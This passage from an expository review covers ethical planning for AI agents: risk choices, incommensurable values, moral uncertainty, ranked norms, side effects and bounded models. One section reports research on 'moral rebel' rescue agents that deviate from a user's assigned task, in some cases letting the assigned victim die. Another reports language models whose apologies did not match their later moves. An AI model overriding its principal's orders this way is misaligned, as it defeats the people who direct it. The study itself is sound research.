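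Thoma gives several reasons for treating each choice on its own. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept, so perhaps designers shouldn't impose one answer. They could let users adjust the machine's attitude to risk, or choose the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes when they don't know the user's. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only when combined with many others. If that choice leads to an accident, users may have watched it happen and have to live with the memory.

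On the other hand, designers make thousands of choices at once, and a cautious rule will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. Whether a particular car ever meets a stumbling pedestrian is also partly luck, which is a reason not to put all the responsibility on its owner. But if designers decide, governments and companies gain control over choices that individuals used to make.

Sharing responsibility between users and designers does not settle how the machine should treat risk, because the machine still has to follow one rule. We also cannot assume that users would agree to a common rule out of self-interest, as they might agree to a driving style that prevents traffic jams. In Thoma's examples, the cases are independent, so a common rule only replaces the cautious choice with the riskier one, without improving anyone's odds in a particular case.

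The argument from large numbers seems stronger for designers in cases like these, because they know that more people will die under the cautious rule. But it only supports choosing the rule with the better average, and doesn't show that the risks are shared fairly among different people, which is a separate problem in traffic.

The argument also assumes that the probabilities are right. Copies of the same software share the same mistakes, so these errors do not average out across copies. If the chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, changing lanes would kill 400 people on average instead of 200, 100 more than staying in lane. Staying in lane becomes the better rule when that chance exceeds 0.15%.

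### Probabilities that nobody knows

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* describes how people cope when they don't know the probabilities. Nobody can leave every uncertainty open, because there would be too many unsettled questions to think about. We therefore reduce our uncertainty to a probability, such as a 90% chance of rain, or simply believe that it will rain.

A designer writing a planning model assigns probabilities to outcomes. A 0.6 from a study of a thousand patients then has the same effect on the plan as a 0.6 from a guess. The 2023 version of hypothetical retrospection allowed estimates in words as well as numbers, but the 2025 algorithm needs numbers because it multiplies the probabilities along each history.

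A rough range for a probability is sometimes enough to choose between actions. In the two-hour insulin case, suppose Hal's chance of dying each hour is q. The expected utility of waiting is −10 × (1 − (1 − q)²), which equals −5 when q is about 0.29. If a doctor knew only that q was between 0.4 and 0.8, stealing would have the higher expected utility. A range of 0.1 to 0.6 would be too wide to determine which action has the higher expected utility.

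A cautious designer might then assume the worst for both people. Assuming that Hal has a high risk of dying while he waits favours stealing, while assuming that Carla will certainly die without her insulin favours waiting. The designer would still have to decide whose worst case matters more.

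## What if values conflict or cannot be compared?

Values can conflict even when the planner knows exactly what will happen, so better probabilities would not settle every choice. Suppose the care robot hears a thud behind the bathroom door. It can go in and look, ask through the door whether the person is all right, or fetch a human carer. The table gives each option invented scores from 0 to 10, followed by its total under three sets of weights for safety, privacy and speed.

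| Option | Safety | Privacy | Speed | Weights 4, 5, 1 | Weights 6, 3, 1 | Weights 7, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go in and look | 9 | 2 | 7 | 53 | 67 | **74** |
| Ask through the door | 5 | 8 | 9 | **69** | 63 | 60 |
| Fetch a carer | 8 | 6 | 3 | 65 | **69** | 71 |

### Weights, priorities and Pareto sets

Each set of weights leads to a different choice. The last two sets differ by a single point moved from privacy to safety, and that change makes the robot walk in on the person instead of fetching somebody.

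Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, only needs a ranking of the options on each value. The robot goes in if safety comes first, and asks through the door if privacy or speed does. It never fetches a carer, because that option is second or third best on every value. With safety first, one point of safety outweighs four points of privacy.

A designer can soften this with a margin, often called slack. If the robot treats safety scores within one point of the best as tied, going in and fetching a carer both remain options, and the robot fetches the carer because that is better for privacy. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a planner that puts the assigned task first and reducing side effects second. The slack limits how much of the task's expected reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. With no slack, the agent would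 accept any side effect for the smallest gain in the task.

A Pareto set contains every option for which no alternative is at least as good on all values and better on at least one. If the robot could also sound an alarm, with scores of 7, 4 and 2, the planner would discard that option because fetching a carer is better on all three values. It would return the three options in the table, and someone would still have to choose between them.

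Weighted sums can also miss compromises, as they did with the policy that gave two residents 4 each. If fetching a carer scored only 6, 5 and 3, it would stay in the Pareto set, but for any choice of weights, one of the other two options would score higher, so a designer who only adjusted the weights would never find it.

### Options that are neither better nor equal

All three methods assume that we can say what we prefer once we know the scores. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025, revised 2026) argues that we sometimes can't, and that machines designed as optimisers cannot recognise these cases.

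Wang's main example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother, and he finds neither option better. Philosophers use the small improvement test to check whether such options are equal. Suppose the student learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. If the options were equal, he would now prefer to join. If he still has no preference, the options are incommensurable.

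A weighted sum never gives this result. With weights of 4, 3 and 1, asking through the door and fetching a carer both score 53. If the speed score for fetching a carer rose from 3 to 4, that option would total 54 and the robot would choose it. Any increase in one total breaks a tie, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Decision theorists use the term "completeness" for the corresponding assumption about preferences, that for any two options, either one is preferred or they are equally good. Planning with a single total requires this assumption whatever the options are, and incommensurable options violate it.

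A Pareto set doesn't require completeness, but it can't show whether options are incommensurable. Wang compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Both are Pareto-optimal, since neither has more of both fruits. One shopper may be indifferent between them, another may prefer the first, and a third may find them incommensurable, yet the Pareto set is the same for all three. Two options can also both be Pareto-optimal when the choice between them is easy, as with preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake.

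Measuring how undecided a machine is doesn't show why it is undecided. A policy may take each of two actions half the time because they are equally good or because the machine lacks information.

Wang describes three problems that follow. In the blockage problem, no single set of precise weights is correct, so a designer who has to enter one cannot represent our values faithfully. This could happen even if every expert were certain that several sets of weights were permissible. Wang thinks aligning machines with the norms of a social role runs into the same problem, because those norms can also produce hard choices.

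The untrustworthiness problem is that we might hesitate to let a machine decide for us if it decides without any difficulty. If Sartre's student had decided that way, we might think something was wrong with him.

The unreliability problem affects systems that learn values from people's choices. Someone who goes on holiday to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking it over, and the data are the same in each case.

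The blockage problem is the most serious for a planner, because it affects the weights themselves. The untrustworthiness problem depends on judging a machine as we would judge a person, and Wang concedes that we have long been content with ordinary software that doesn't recognise hard choices. Wang also doesn't want every machine to stop when a choice is hard, since a car that handed each one to its driver would be dangerous.

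### Planning with options that someone has declared incomparable

A planner can work with incomparable outcomes if a person identifies them first. In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) give the example of a robot bee that pollinates Bob's garden. Bob most wants it to pollinate the tulips first and then another kind of flower. The worst outcome is that it pollinates no flowers, only daisies or only orchids. Bob cannot compare the two outcomes in between, which are pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds of flower without starting with the tulips.

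Rain, a bird and a limited battery make the outcome uncertain, so the planner has to compare the probabilities of different outcomes. In one version of the method, it calculates three probabilities for each policy: the chance of the best outcome, the chance of the best outcome or the "two kinds" outcome, and the chance of the best outcome or "tulips alone". One policy beats another if all three of its probabilities are at least as high and at least one is higher.

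Suppose two policies each achieve the best outcome with probability 0.3. The first gives "two kinds" a probability of 0.5 and "tulips alone" 0.1, and the second reverses these. The first policy then has a 0.8 probability of "two kinds" or better and a 0.4 probability of "tulips alone" or better. For the second policy, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8, so neither policy is better than the other. This remains true if the second policy's probability of "tulips alone" rises to 0.52. If Bob were indifferent between the two middle outcomes, they would count as one, the original policies would be equal, and the increase would make the second policy better.

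This planner therefore passes the small improvement test, which Wang's general claim about optimisers seems to rule out. But it passes only because Bob has said which outcomes he can't compare, so Wang is still right that the optimisation did not discover this. The planner also ends with a set of undefeated policies, and the case study by Rahmani and colleagues examines how different weights affect the results. The choice between incomparable outcomes then depends on weights again, though only among policies that respect Bob's stated preferences.

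Wang's own proposal is an ensemble of reward functions with slightly different weights, all of them permissible. The machine prefers one option to another only when every function in the ensemble ranks it higher. This follows the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

The three sets of weights in the bathroom example could form such an ensemble. They favour three different options, so the robot would report a hard choice. If the carer were slightly faster, that option would gain one point under each set, for totals of 66, 70 and 72, but the sets would still favour different options. All three would still rank the alarm below the carer, so the robot would not report that comparison as hard.

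Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and has not tested it. Using it requires deciding which weights are permissible instead of which are correct, and that decision determines how often the robot gets stuck. A wide enough range of permissible weights would make nearly every choice hard.

### The view that hardness is ignorance

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, believe that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal, and that a choice seems hard only because we don't know which is the case. Wang cites a 2022 paper by Paul Forrester for this view, calls it a minority position, and rejects it without arguing against it at length.

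An epistemicist can explain the student's reaction to the small improvement test. If he has no idea whether joining the fight is much better or much worse than staying, a slight improvement to one option gives him little reason to make up his mind. His reaction shows that he doesn't believe the options are equal, but ignorance explains this just as well as incommensurability does.

Wang answers that the student could know exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare, and still find the choice hard. The epistemicist can reply that the student would still not know how much each of these matters. They then disagree about whether there is a correct weighting that nobody knows, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

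Whether any set of weights is correct makes a practical difference to a planner. Suppose one of the three sets is correct and each is equally likely to be. Averaging the totals gives 68.3 for fetching a carer, 64.7 for going in and 64 for asking, so the robot should fetch a carer. If no set is correct, averaging lacks this justification, and the ensemble's result, that the choice is hard, is more accurate. The robot still has to choose, because someone may be lying on the bathroom floor.

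### Resolving a hard choice

Wang calls this further difficulty the resolution problem. A person resolves a hard choice by starting with no preference and forming one by thinking it over, without learning new facts. If Sartre's student deliberates and joins the fight, he changes his priorities and, to some extent, the kind of person he is, which would not happen if he decided by coin toss.

Relying on expert opinion, Wang assumes that no existing machine can revise its objectives as people do. Some algorithms modify their own reward functions, but they follow a procedure that people designed for human purposes.

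This leaves three ways to deal with a hard choice. The machine can ask a person, pick at random, or be autonomous enough to change its own objectives. Asking a person takes time, and in the bathroom example it is one of the options, with a speed of 3. A random pick is fine for choosing a holiday but seems wrong for a choice like the student's. A machine that changes its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours, and its decisions would be harder to explain. Wang also points out that people may want to keep some value judgements for themselves, and leaves open whether machines that can change their objectives are worth the risk.

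### Not knowing which moral theory is right

Moral uncertainty is a separate problem from conflict between values. Someone can be certain that loyalty and family both matter and still face a hard choice between them. Moral uncertainty arises when someone doesn't know whether to follow, for example, utilitarianism or deontology, even if each theory's answer is clear. Kolker and colleagues' planner handles this uncertainty by giving theories the same rank, while an earlier approach used voting.

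Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, gave each theory a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly the agent or its designer believes in it. The simplest method is to multiply each theory's score Wᵢ by its credence Cᵢ and add the results:

R = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ

Weighting theories by credence only works if they share a scale. In the paper's trolley problem, pulling the switch kills one person and doing nothing kills X people. Utilitarianism scores these −1 and −X, and deontology, which objects only to harm the agent causes, scores them −1 and 0. With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, the agent pulls the switch when X is above 2. But neither theory fixes its units, so the designer could also have multiplied the deontological scores by ten, and the agent would then pull the switch only when X is above 11.

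Ecoffet and Lehman therefore wanted a theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of the numbers it assigns. In their first method, Nash voting, each theory gets its own learning sub-agent and an equal voting budget. At each step, the sub-agents vote for or against every action. The program multiplies each vote by its theory's credence, takes the action with the highest total, and reduces each sub-agent's budget according to the votes it cast.

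The sub-agents learned to vote tactically. In a single trolley problem, both used all their votes on the action they preferred, so the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know the stakes of the second, the sub-agents sometimes saved their votes if little was at stake in the first.

Another experiment added a third option. The agent could push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley towards two people, or let it hit X people. These options scored −1, −2 and −X under utilitarianism, and −4, −1 and 0 under deontology. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never chose to switch, even though switching looks like a sensible compromise, because it did not score highest under either theory.

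Their second method, variance voting, calculates the votes directly from the theories' scores, which rules out tactical voting. It divides each theory's scores by their typical spread over the situations the agent meets. A theory therefore has more influence in situations where its scores for the options differ more than usual. With this method, the agent chose the compromise when the credences were close enough. For example, if it only ever faced this dilemma with ten people on the main track, the formula would make it switch whenever its credence in utilitarianism was between about 0.23 and 0.88.

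Variance voting has a different flaw, in that adding an option neither theory favours can change the agent's decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the basic trolley problem, with scores of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. This increases the spread of the utilitarian scores far more, which weakens the utilitarian vote on the other actions. With ten people at risk and a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the agent pulls the switch when doomsday is unavailable, but does nothing and lets the ten die when it is available.

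Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule without chance cannot both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter always decides. The experiments used tiny grid worlds, with the credence in each theory set by hand. They also assumed that each theory ranks all actions completely, so the vote could not have included a theory that allows for hard choices, where the actions cannot be fully ranked.

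### Agents with ranked norms

A designer who is sure of the values and their order still needs an agent that can learn to follow them. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 98 small simulated dilemmas based on the trolley problem. The agent has to reach a goal on a grid and can pull levers or push people, animals and robots on the way.

In Rosen and colleagues' method, a designer ranks the norms, and each norm gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent's policy respects it. The method then takes a weighted average of the scores, using very unequal weights. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1, so an improvement of 0.01 on the first outweighs any change in the second. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that fixed weights cannot reproduce strict priority exactly. In this example, a gain on the second norm can still outweigh a loss of less than 0.005 on the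 first.

In one scenario, doing nothing lets five people die, pulling a lever kills three, and pushing a bystander onto the track kills one. Suppose the first norm forbids causing harm by pushing, and the second is to minimise deaths. Doing nothing then scores 0.995, the lever 0.997 and the push 0.004. This is the order the designer wanted, but two extra deaths change the score by only 0.002, so a system could average 0.99 despite many avoidable deaths.

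The researchers compared five kinds of agent. One acted at random, and one used a standard algorithm, PPO, to learn from the task reward alone. Another, "PPO Shaped", learned from the task reward minus a multiple of a moral cost. The last two, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, learned to maximise the task reward while keeping the moral cost below a limit. The table shows four of the 14 results. In the first two scenarios, harm to humans ranks above harm to animals and robots, while in the others, avoiding direct, personal harm comes first.

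| Scenario | PPO Shaped | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard switch | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.297 |
| Seven-way switch | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Standard push | 0.889 | 0.764 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.508 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.955 |

PPO Shaped had the highest score in all 14 cases. Plain PPO did worse than random behaviour in 12 of them, and PPO-Lagrangian did worse in 13, so setting a limit on moral cost does not guarantee that an agent will learn to stay within it. The random agent's score of 0.955 probably results from the lopsided weights, since an agent that rarely pushes anyone satisfies the top norm without having learned to.

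The success of PPO Shaped gives only limited support to weighted sums. The model's moral cost uses the same norms and weights as the test, so experts had already specified almost exactly what the researchers would measure. Nobody could do this for a household where the relevant events are not known in advance. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that every norm must have its own rank, which excludes tragic dilemmas between norms of equal force.

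### Agents that depart from their orders

An agent's duties can also come from different sources, such as an order and a person in need. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) study agents that may deviate from an assigned task for moral reasons. In their simulation, a user orders a rescue vehicle to save one victim, John, but the vehicle may meet other victims on the way. Each victim can survive only until a deadline. The vehicle can carry two people and should avoid hazard zones.

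All five of their agents start with the same plan, a list of small tasks, but follow different rules for changing it along the way. The table shows what each agent does in the researchers' example, where two other victims, Sheila and Max, also need help. The last column shows how often each agent completed its assigned rescue in 1,000 random scenarios in which crossing a hazard broke a norm but took no extra time.

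| Agent | Rule for changing the plan | What it does in the example | Assigned rescue completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | none | drives straight to John through the hazards | 100% |
| Utilitarian | collect another victim if this raises utility | collects Sheila, and John's deadline passes | 63.3% |
| Deontic | avoid hazards | saves John by a longer route | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | both of these rules | collects Sheila by a safe route, and John's deadline passes | 50.7% |
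| Dutiful | both, but only if the assigned rescue is still possible | saves John, then collects Max | 81.1% |

The utility function gives 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board. It deducts 100 for each death, plus smaller amounts for hazards and time. The agent compares its current utility with the utility it would have just after picking up another victim. If John's deadline falls after that pickup, his death doesn't count against the detour.

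Because these agents look only a short way ahead, the dutiful agent rescued more people on average (1.54) than the utilitarian-deontic agent (1.36), even though it follows the same rules plus one more restriction. An extra restriction can't help an agent that already finds the plan that saves the most people. The difference therefore comes more from how far ahead these agents look than from utilitarianism. A utilitarian agent that planned to the end of the mission would have counted John.

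When each move into a hazard took six time units instead of one, the deontic agent completed 81.3% of assigned rescues and the amoral agent 72.6%, because the safe route was often quicker. Without the extra time, avoiding hazards left nearly one in five assigned victims unsaved, although in that case the model represented no harm from the hazards.

The dutiful agent gives its order strict priority over helping anyone else. It would drive past two people it could save if stopping meant losing the one it was sent for, and its rules allow only one extra rescue per mission. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues point out that other domains would need their own rules. If the agent leaves Sheila behind and she dies, the model counts her death but gives the agent no further duty, such as reporting where it last saw her.

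### Duties that remain after the choice

In the bathroom example, suppose the robot goes in and finds that the person only dropped a bottle. Going in may have been right, but the robot still owes an apology for intruding. As with the broken dinner promise, a planner that returns only the winning option and its total of 74 leaves out this obligation.

In logic, a contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises when an agent breaks another duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives a simple example in which an agent ought to keep the medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to see that someone places an order. The researchers checked for such an obligation in a simulated drone by forcing it to break a duty and then testing what it ought to do from there.

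Duties that apply only when another duty has been broken are hard to represent if a model only separates ideal situations from all others. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses the example of a rule against having a dog and a second rule that anyone who has one must have a fence. Having a dog is never ideal, with or without a fence, so a model with two categories gives no reason to build a fence. The model needs at least three levels: no dog, a dog with a fence, and a dog without a fence.

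Penalties can fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* acknowledges that its method can punish an agent equally for breaking a duty whether or not it then makes amends. A designer could instead deduct 10 points for an intrusion without an apology and 4 for one with an apology. But if an apology earned more points than the intrusion lost, the best policy would be to intrude in order to apologise.

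Work on this is at an early stage. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), a formal model of how actions create obligations, leaves duties of repair to future work. The review *AI Apology* (2024) found very few technical studies, the earliest from 2023. In that study, Harland and colleagues built a learning agent with several objectives. The agent acts, assesses whether its behaviour conflicted with what people want, apologises, and corrects itself.

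A robot that apologises also has to behave differently afterwards. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) examined this in language models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told two copies of the same model how the last round had supposedly gone. Each copy could apologise, and then both chose their next move.

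The models' words often did not match their actions. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both sides had cooperated. In a second experiment, an apologising agent could take on part of the other's penalty. After one side had defected, apologies with this compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude or Mistral.

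The agents in these games had not done what they apologised for, and Ufeoshi and colleagues observed only one further move, so the results may not carry over to a machine that has wronged someone. But the results suggest that a planner should treat repair as a set of tasks. After the intrusion, the care robot could delete any images it took, tell the person it came in, and ask what it should do the next time it hears a thud.

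## What is left out before planning starts?

The care robot could compare entering the bathroom with fetching a carer only because a designer had put both options in its model. Before a planner starts, people decide which facts the model records, which actions it offers, whose interests count, how far ahead to look and whether the values can change once the planner is running.

### Value judgements in each part of the model

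Nashed and colleagues contrast planning models with software that makes predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Predictive software extracts patterns from data, whereas the developers of a planning model mostly write down what they think is or will be true of the world, often with little data to check it against. Each part of the model requires a different judgement.

The planner can treat two situations differently only if the model records a fact that distinguishes them. Ethical behaviour may depend on facts that the task doesn't require, such as pedestrian traffic for the self-driving car. Suppose a friend is visiting the person in the robot's care. The visit doesn't affect the task of giving medicine, but offering a pill in front of the friend reveals an illness. If the model doesn't record visitors, the robot can't plan to wait until the friend has gone.

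Nashed and colleagues consider the list of actions less controversial, because it usually just reflects what the machine can do. A car, for example, can send only a limited set of commands to its motors. They add that this is less clear when one planner works on top of another. The care robot's actions are similarly abstract. A robot that can offer a pill aloud can also ask why the person doesn't want it. A designer who leaves that action out has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the person's reasons for refusing don't matter.

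Relying on a probability can also be a moral choice, even when the probability is accurate. In the power company example, the model may correctly predict that one neighbourhood will probably have shortages, and the planner may cut its power or raise its prices to balance the network. But the shortages could be likely because the authorities have neglected the infrastructure there, and such neglect can correlate with race. The optimal plan then makes an existing injustice worse. Similarly, the care robot's 0.8 probability of acceptance might be accurate because the person has learned that the robot will keep asking.

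The reward function requires a judgement about how much each outcome matters. The robot's designer valued a step of good health at 10 points and the nuisance of an offer at −1. The person who has to put up with the offers might have chosen different numbers.

The horizon and the discount factor determine which later harms count. Suppose a robot fetches everything a person needs, which is worth 1 point a day in convenience. After 60 days without walking, the person can no longer manage the stairs, which subtracts 5 points a day. Over 30 days, fetching earns 30 points. Over 90 days, it earns 90 and loses 150, so the robot should have let the person walk. An infinite horizon doesn't guarantee that the plan will avoid this harm. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the convenience is worth 10 points in total, and the lost mobility subtracts only about 0.09.

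Few of these choices receive much scrutiny. Nashed and colleagues call the choice of facts something of a "dark art" that depends on instinct and expert advice. Published papers often list the variables without justifying them. The researchers knew of no studies on how developers design such models.

### Moral communities

In moral philosophy, the moral community is the set of beings whose interests an agent should take into account. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, add this idea to the method that keeps the task model separate from the ethical constraints. Their moral community model gives a member a set of possible states and a value function, which says how well that member can expect to fare from each state. They distinguish three kinds of system:

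- An **inclusive** system models every member of the community.
- A **selective** system models only some of them.
- An **exclusive** system models none, so its rules determine implicitly whom it protects.

Suppose the care robot's moral community consists of the person it cares for, that person's husband and a cleaner. An inclusive robot would model all three, and a selective one might leave out the cleaner. An exclusive robot might follow only rules such as "never enter the bathroom uninvited".

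Rules can leave people out unintentionally. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein give the example of a duty to tell the truth, which covers only those who can communicate. A duty to stay in lane protects other motorists but may not reflect what cyclists or construction workers need. Developers are less likely to forget a group if they have to list everyone. But a system is "inclusive" if it models everyone in the community as the designer defined it. If the designer never counted the cleaner as a member, a robot that models only the other two people is still inclusive.

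The researchers tested the idea on simulated cars merging from two lanes into one. A car with the right of way can let another car in or continue, and each car loses a point for every time step before it reaches the single lane. Without ethical constraints, the car always continues. They tried three moral principles, each with an adjustable tolerance:

- **Act utilitarianism:** the expected total value for the other cars must be within the tolerance of the best total the car could achieve for them.
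- **The Golden Rule:** the car may not lower any other car's expected value by more than the tolerance.
- **The veil of ignorance:** the car's prospects may not differ by more than the tolerance from those of another car in the same situation, ignoring certain facts such as which lane each is in. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what people would choose if they didn't know their own circumstances.

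The table shows which tolerances lead to each kind of behaviour, for policies that pick one fixed action in each state.

| Principle | No policy is allowed | Always lets others in | Depends on the state | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | below 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | from 3.8 |
| Golden Rule | never | never | below 0.48 | from 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with a higher accident risk | below 0.5 | never | never | from 0.5 |
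| Veil of ignorance, ignoring lanes | below 1.69 | never | never | from 1.69 |

The tolerances aren't comparable between rows, because the utilitarian principle adds up the effects on all the cars and the Golden Rule is applied to each car separately. The third row is the most useful for safety. When every available action endangers another car too much, the Golden Rule planner returns no policy instead of an unsafe one. The utilitarian planner always returns a policy, because one of the available actions is the best even if it is bad.

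For simplicity, the moral community in this experiment contains only nearby vehicles. The researchers give roadside construction as a reason a lane might close, but the model does not include the construction workers.

### Harms that the model does not predict

Including people in a model protects them only if the planner also has information about how its actions affect them. The utilitarian and Golden Rule planners use one set of probabilities for where the other cars are likely to be and another for how the planning car's moves change those cars' positions. The researchers replaced each set with uniform probabilities and ran the planners again.

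| Principle | Guesses about where the cars are | Guesses about effects on them |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | depends on the state below 23.43, then always continues | always continues |
| Golden Rule | no policy below 60, then always continues | always continues |

A car whose model leaves out its effects on others behaves exactly like a car with no ethical constraints, even at a tolerance of zero. For the utilitarian planner, this follows from the definition. If the model predicts that every action affects others equally, all actions pass the test and the planner chooses based on the car's own travel time. The model doesn't predict the harm the car causes by delaying others.

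*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines negative side effects as undesired, unmodelled effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* uses a broader definition that covers any real change caused by a plan but not explicitly prescribed by the goal. That includes harmless and welcome changes, so someone still has to judge which ones are bad.

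Saisubramanian and colleagues formally define N(ζ, E) as the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows ζ, a sequence of states and actions, in environment E. The penalty also depends on the user's tolerance. The same plan can therefore be harmless in one home and unacceptable in another, so side effects are hard to specify before the machine is in use.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and caught it. The problem emerged only after people in Asia began using the product, which suggests that the designers had not considered people who sleep on the floor. Another robot vacuum cleaner, in Florida, ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Side effects like these are hard to anticipate because they don't stop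 the machine from continuing its task. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* is a public collection of such cases.

One response is to make the agent cautious about changing anything. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first looks for a plan that changes none of the features it is unsure about. If there isn't one, it asks a person which of those features it may change. Other methods penalise any departure from a baseline state, which can also discourage welcome changes. Shah and colleagues instead infer people's preferences from the initial state of the environment, since people have usually arranged it to suit themselves. That assumption is weaker in a care setting, where a pile of unopened post may mean that someone wants it left alone or that they can no longer reach it.

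Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent gather feedback about its side effects, learn to predict the penalty for each action, and plan again. The task still comes first, but the agent can accept somewhat worse task performance to reduce side effects. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that the method mitigated side effects in three test domains. The 2020 survey warns that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical harms, because the task has priority.

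The method also requires a state description detailed enough to learn from. Suppose the care robot carries laundry through the living room every afternoon, and the person in its care is asleep there half the time. A detour avoids waking them but takes two minutes longer. The slack allows an average loss of one minute per trip. If the model records whether the person is asleep, the robot can take the detour only when necessary, losing one minute on average and never waking them. If it doesn't, the robot has to use the same route every day. A daily detour would exceed the slack, so the robot takes the direct route and wakes the person on half the afternoons, however much feedback it gets.

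Recent work has concentrated on collecting the feedback more efficiently. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method that first selects the states in which an answer would matter most, then chooses the form of question expected to provide the most information, given its cost and the chance that the person will answer. In simulations, the method needed relatively little feedback. It makes better use of people's answers, but the robot in the living room would still need to be able to tell whether someone is asleep.

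Another option is to change the surroundings instead of the agent's model. In "environment shaping", the agent shares examples of its planned behaviour with a human helper, who estimates what the agent will do and makes small changes to the environment to prevent side effects. This can eliminate side effects that the agent could not avoid by itself. In the care robot's home, somebody could move the armchair to a quieter room. The person who likes to sleep by the living-room window would then have to sleep elsewhere because the robot's model is limited.

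### Breadth, depth and regret

A simplified model can lead to bad decisions even if the planner knows everyone's welfare and every effect of its actions. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give a way to calculate the loss. They represent the full situation as a graph with a node for each morally relevant being and an edge wherever one being's state or treatment directly affects another. The total welfare U(s) in state s is a sum of one term for each node and one for each edge. The true value of a plan is its discounted welfare over all future steps:

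M* = Σₜ γᵗ U(s(t))

A planner with limited resources simplifies in two ways. It can merge several beings into one unit, and it can stop looking ahead after H steps. The breadth of the model is the number of units plus the number of connections between them:

b = |V| + |E|

The depth is H. The regret is what the simplification costs in true value:

regret = M*(best possible plan) − M*(plan chosen with the simplified model)

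By definition, a planner must treat everyone it has merged into one unit identically at every step.

In an invented example, a care robot can wake either of two patients for medicine at seven in the morning. One needs it then, while the other has slept badly and could take it later without harm. They have separate rooms, so waking one doesn't disturb the other.

| Plan | First patient | Second patient | Total |
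|---|---|---|---|
| Wake only the first | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Wake both | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Wake neither | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Wake only the second | −4 | −5 | −9 |

If the model treats the patients as two units, the robot wakes only the first, for a total of 8. If the model merges them into "the patients", the robot can only wake both or neither. It wakes both, for a total of 1, so the regret is 8 − 1 = 7. The second patient bears the whole loss, getting −5 instead of 2, but the regret doesn't show this because it is a total.

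Merging people does save resources. Kanwal and colleagues use a simple formula for the cost of planning:

cost = αb + βbHᵖ

Here α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. If all three are 1 and the budget is 12, a model with both patients (b = 2) can look 5 steps ahead, while the merged model (b = 1) can look 11. If the medicine causes a problem at the eighth step, only the merged model looks far enough ahead to include it, but with that model the robot can't treat the patients differently.

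Kanwal and colleagues work through a larger example about moderating an online network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the groups. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment that spreads later. The table shows the value of three options for planners that look different distances ahead.

| Steps considered | Do nothing | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
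|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | −1.304 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead also sanctions the connector, because it misses the resentment that will later spread through the connector's links. Its regret is about 0.32. A planner that merges the connector with the extremists has the same regret no matter how far it looks ahead, because it can't sanction the extremists alone. But a model with three units, one each for the extremists, the connector and the moderates, still allows the best plan, because it merges only people who should be treated alike.

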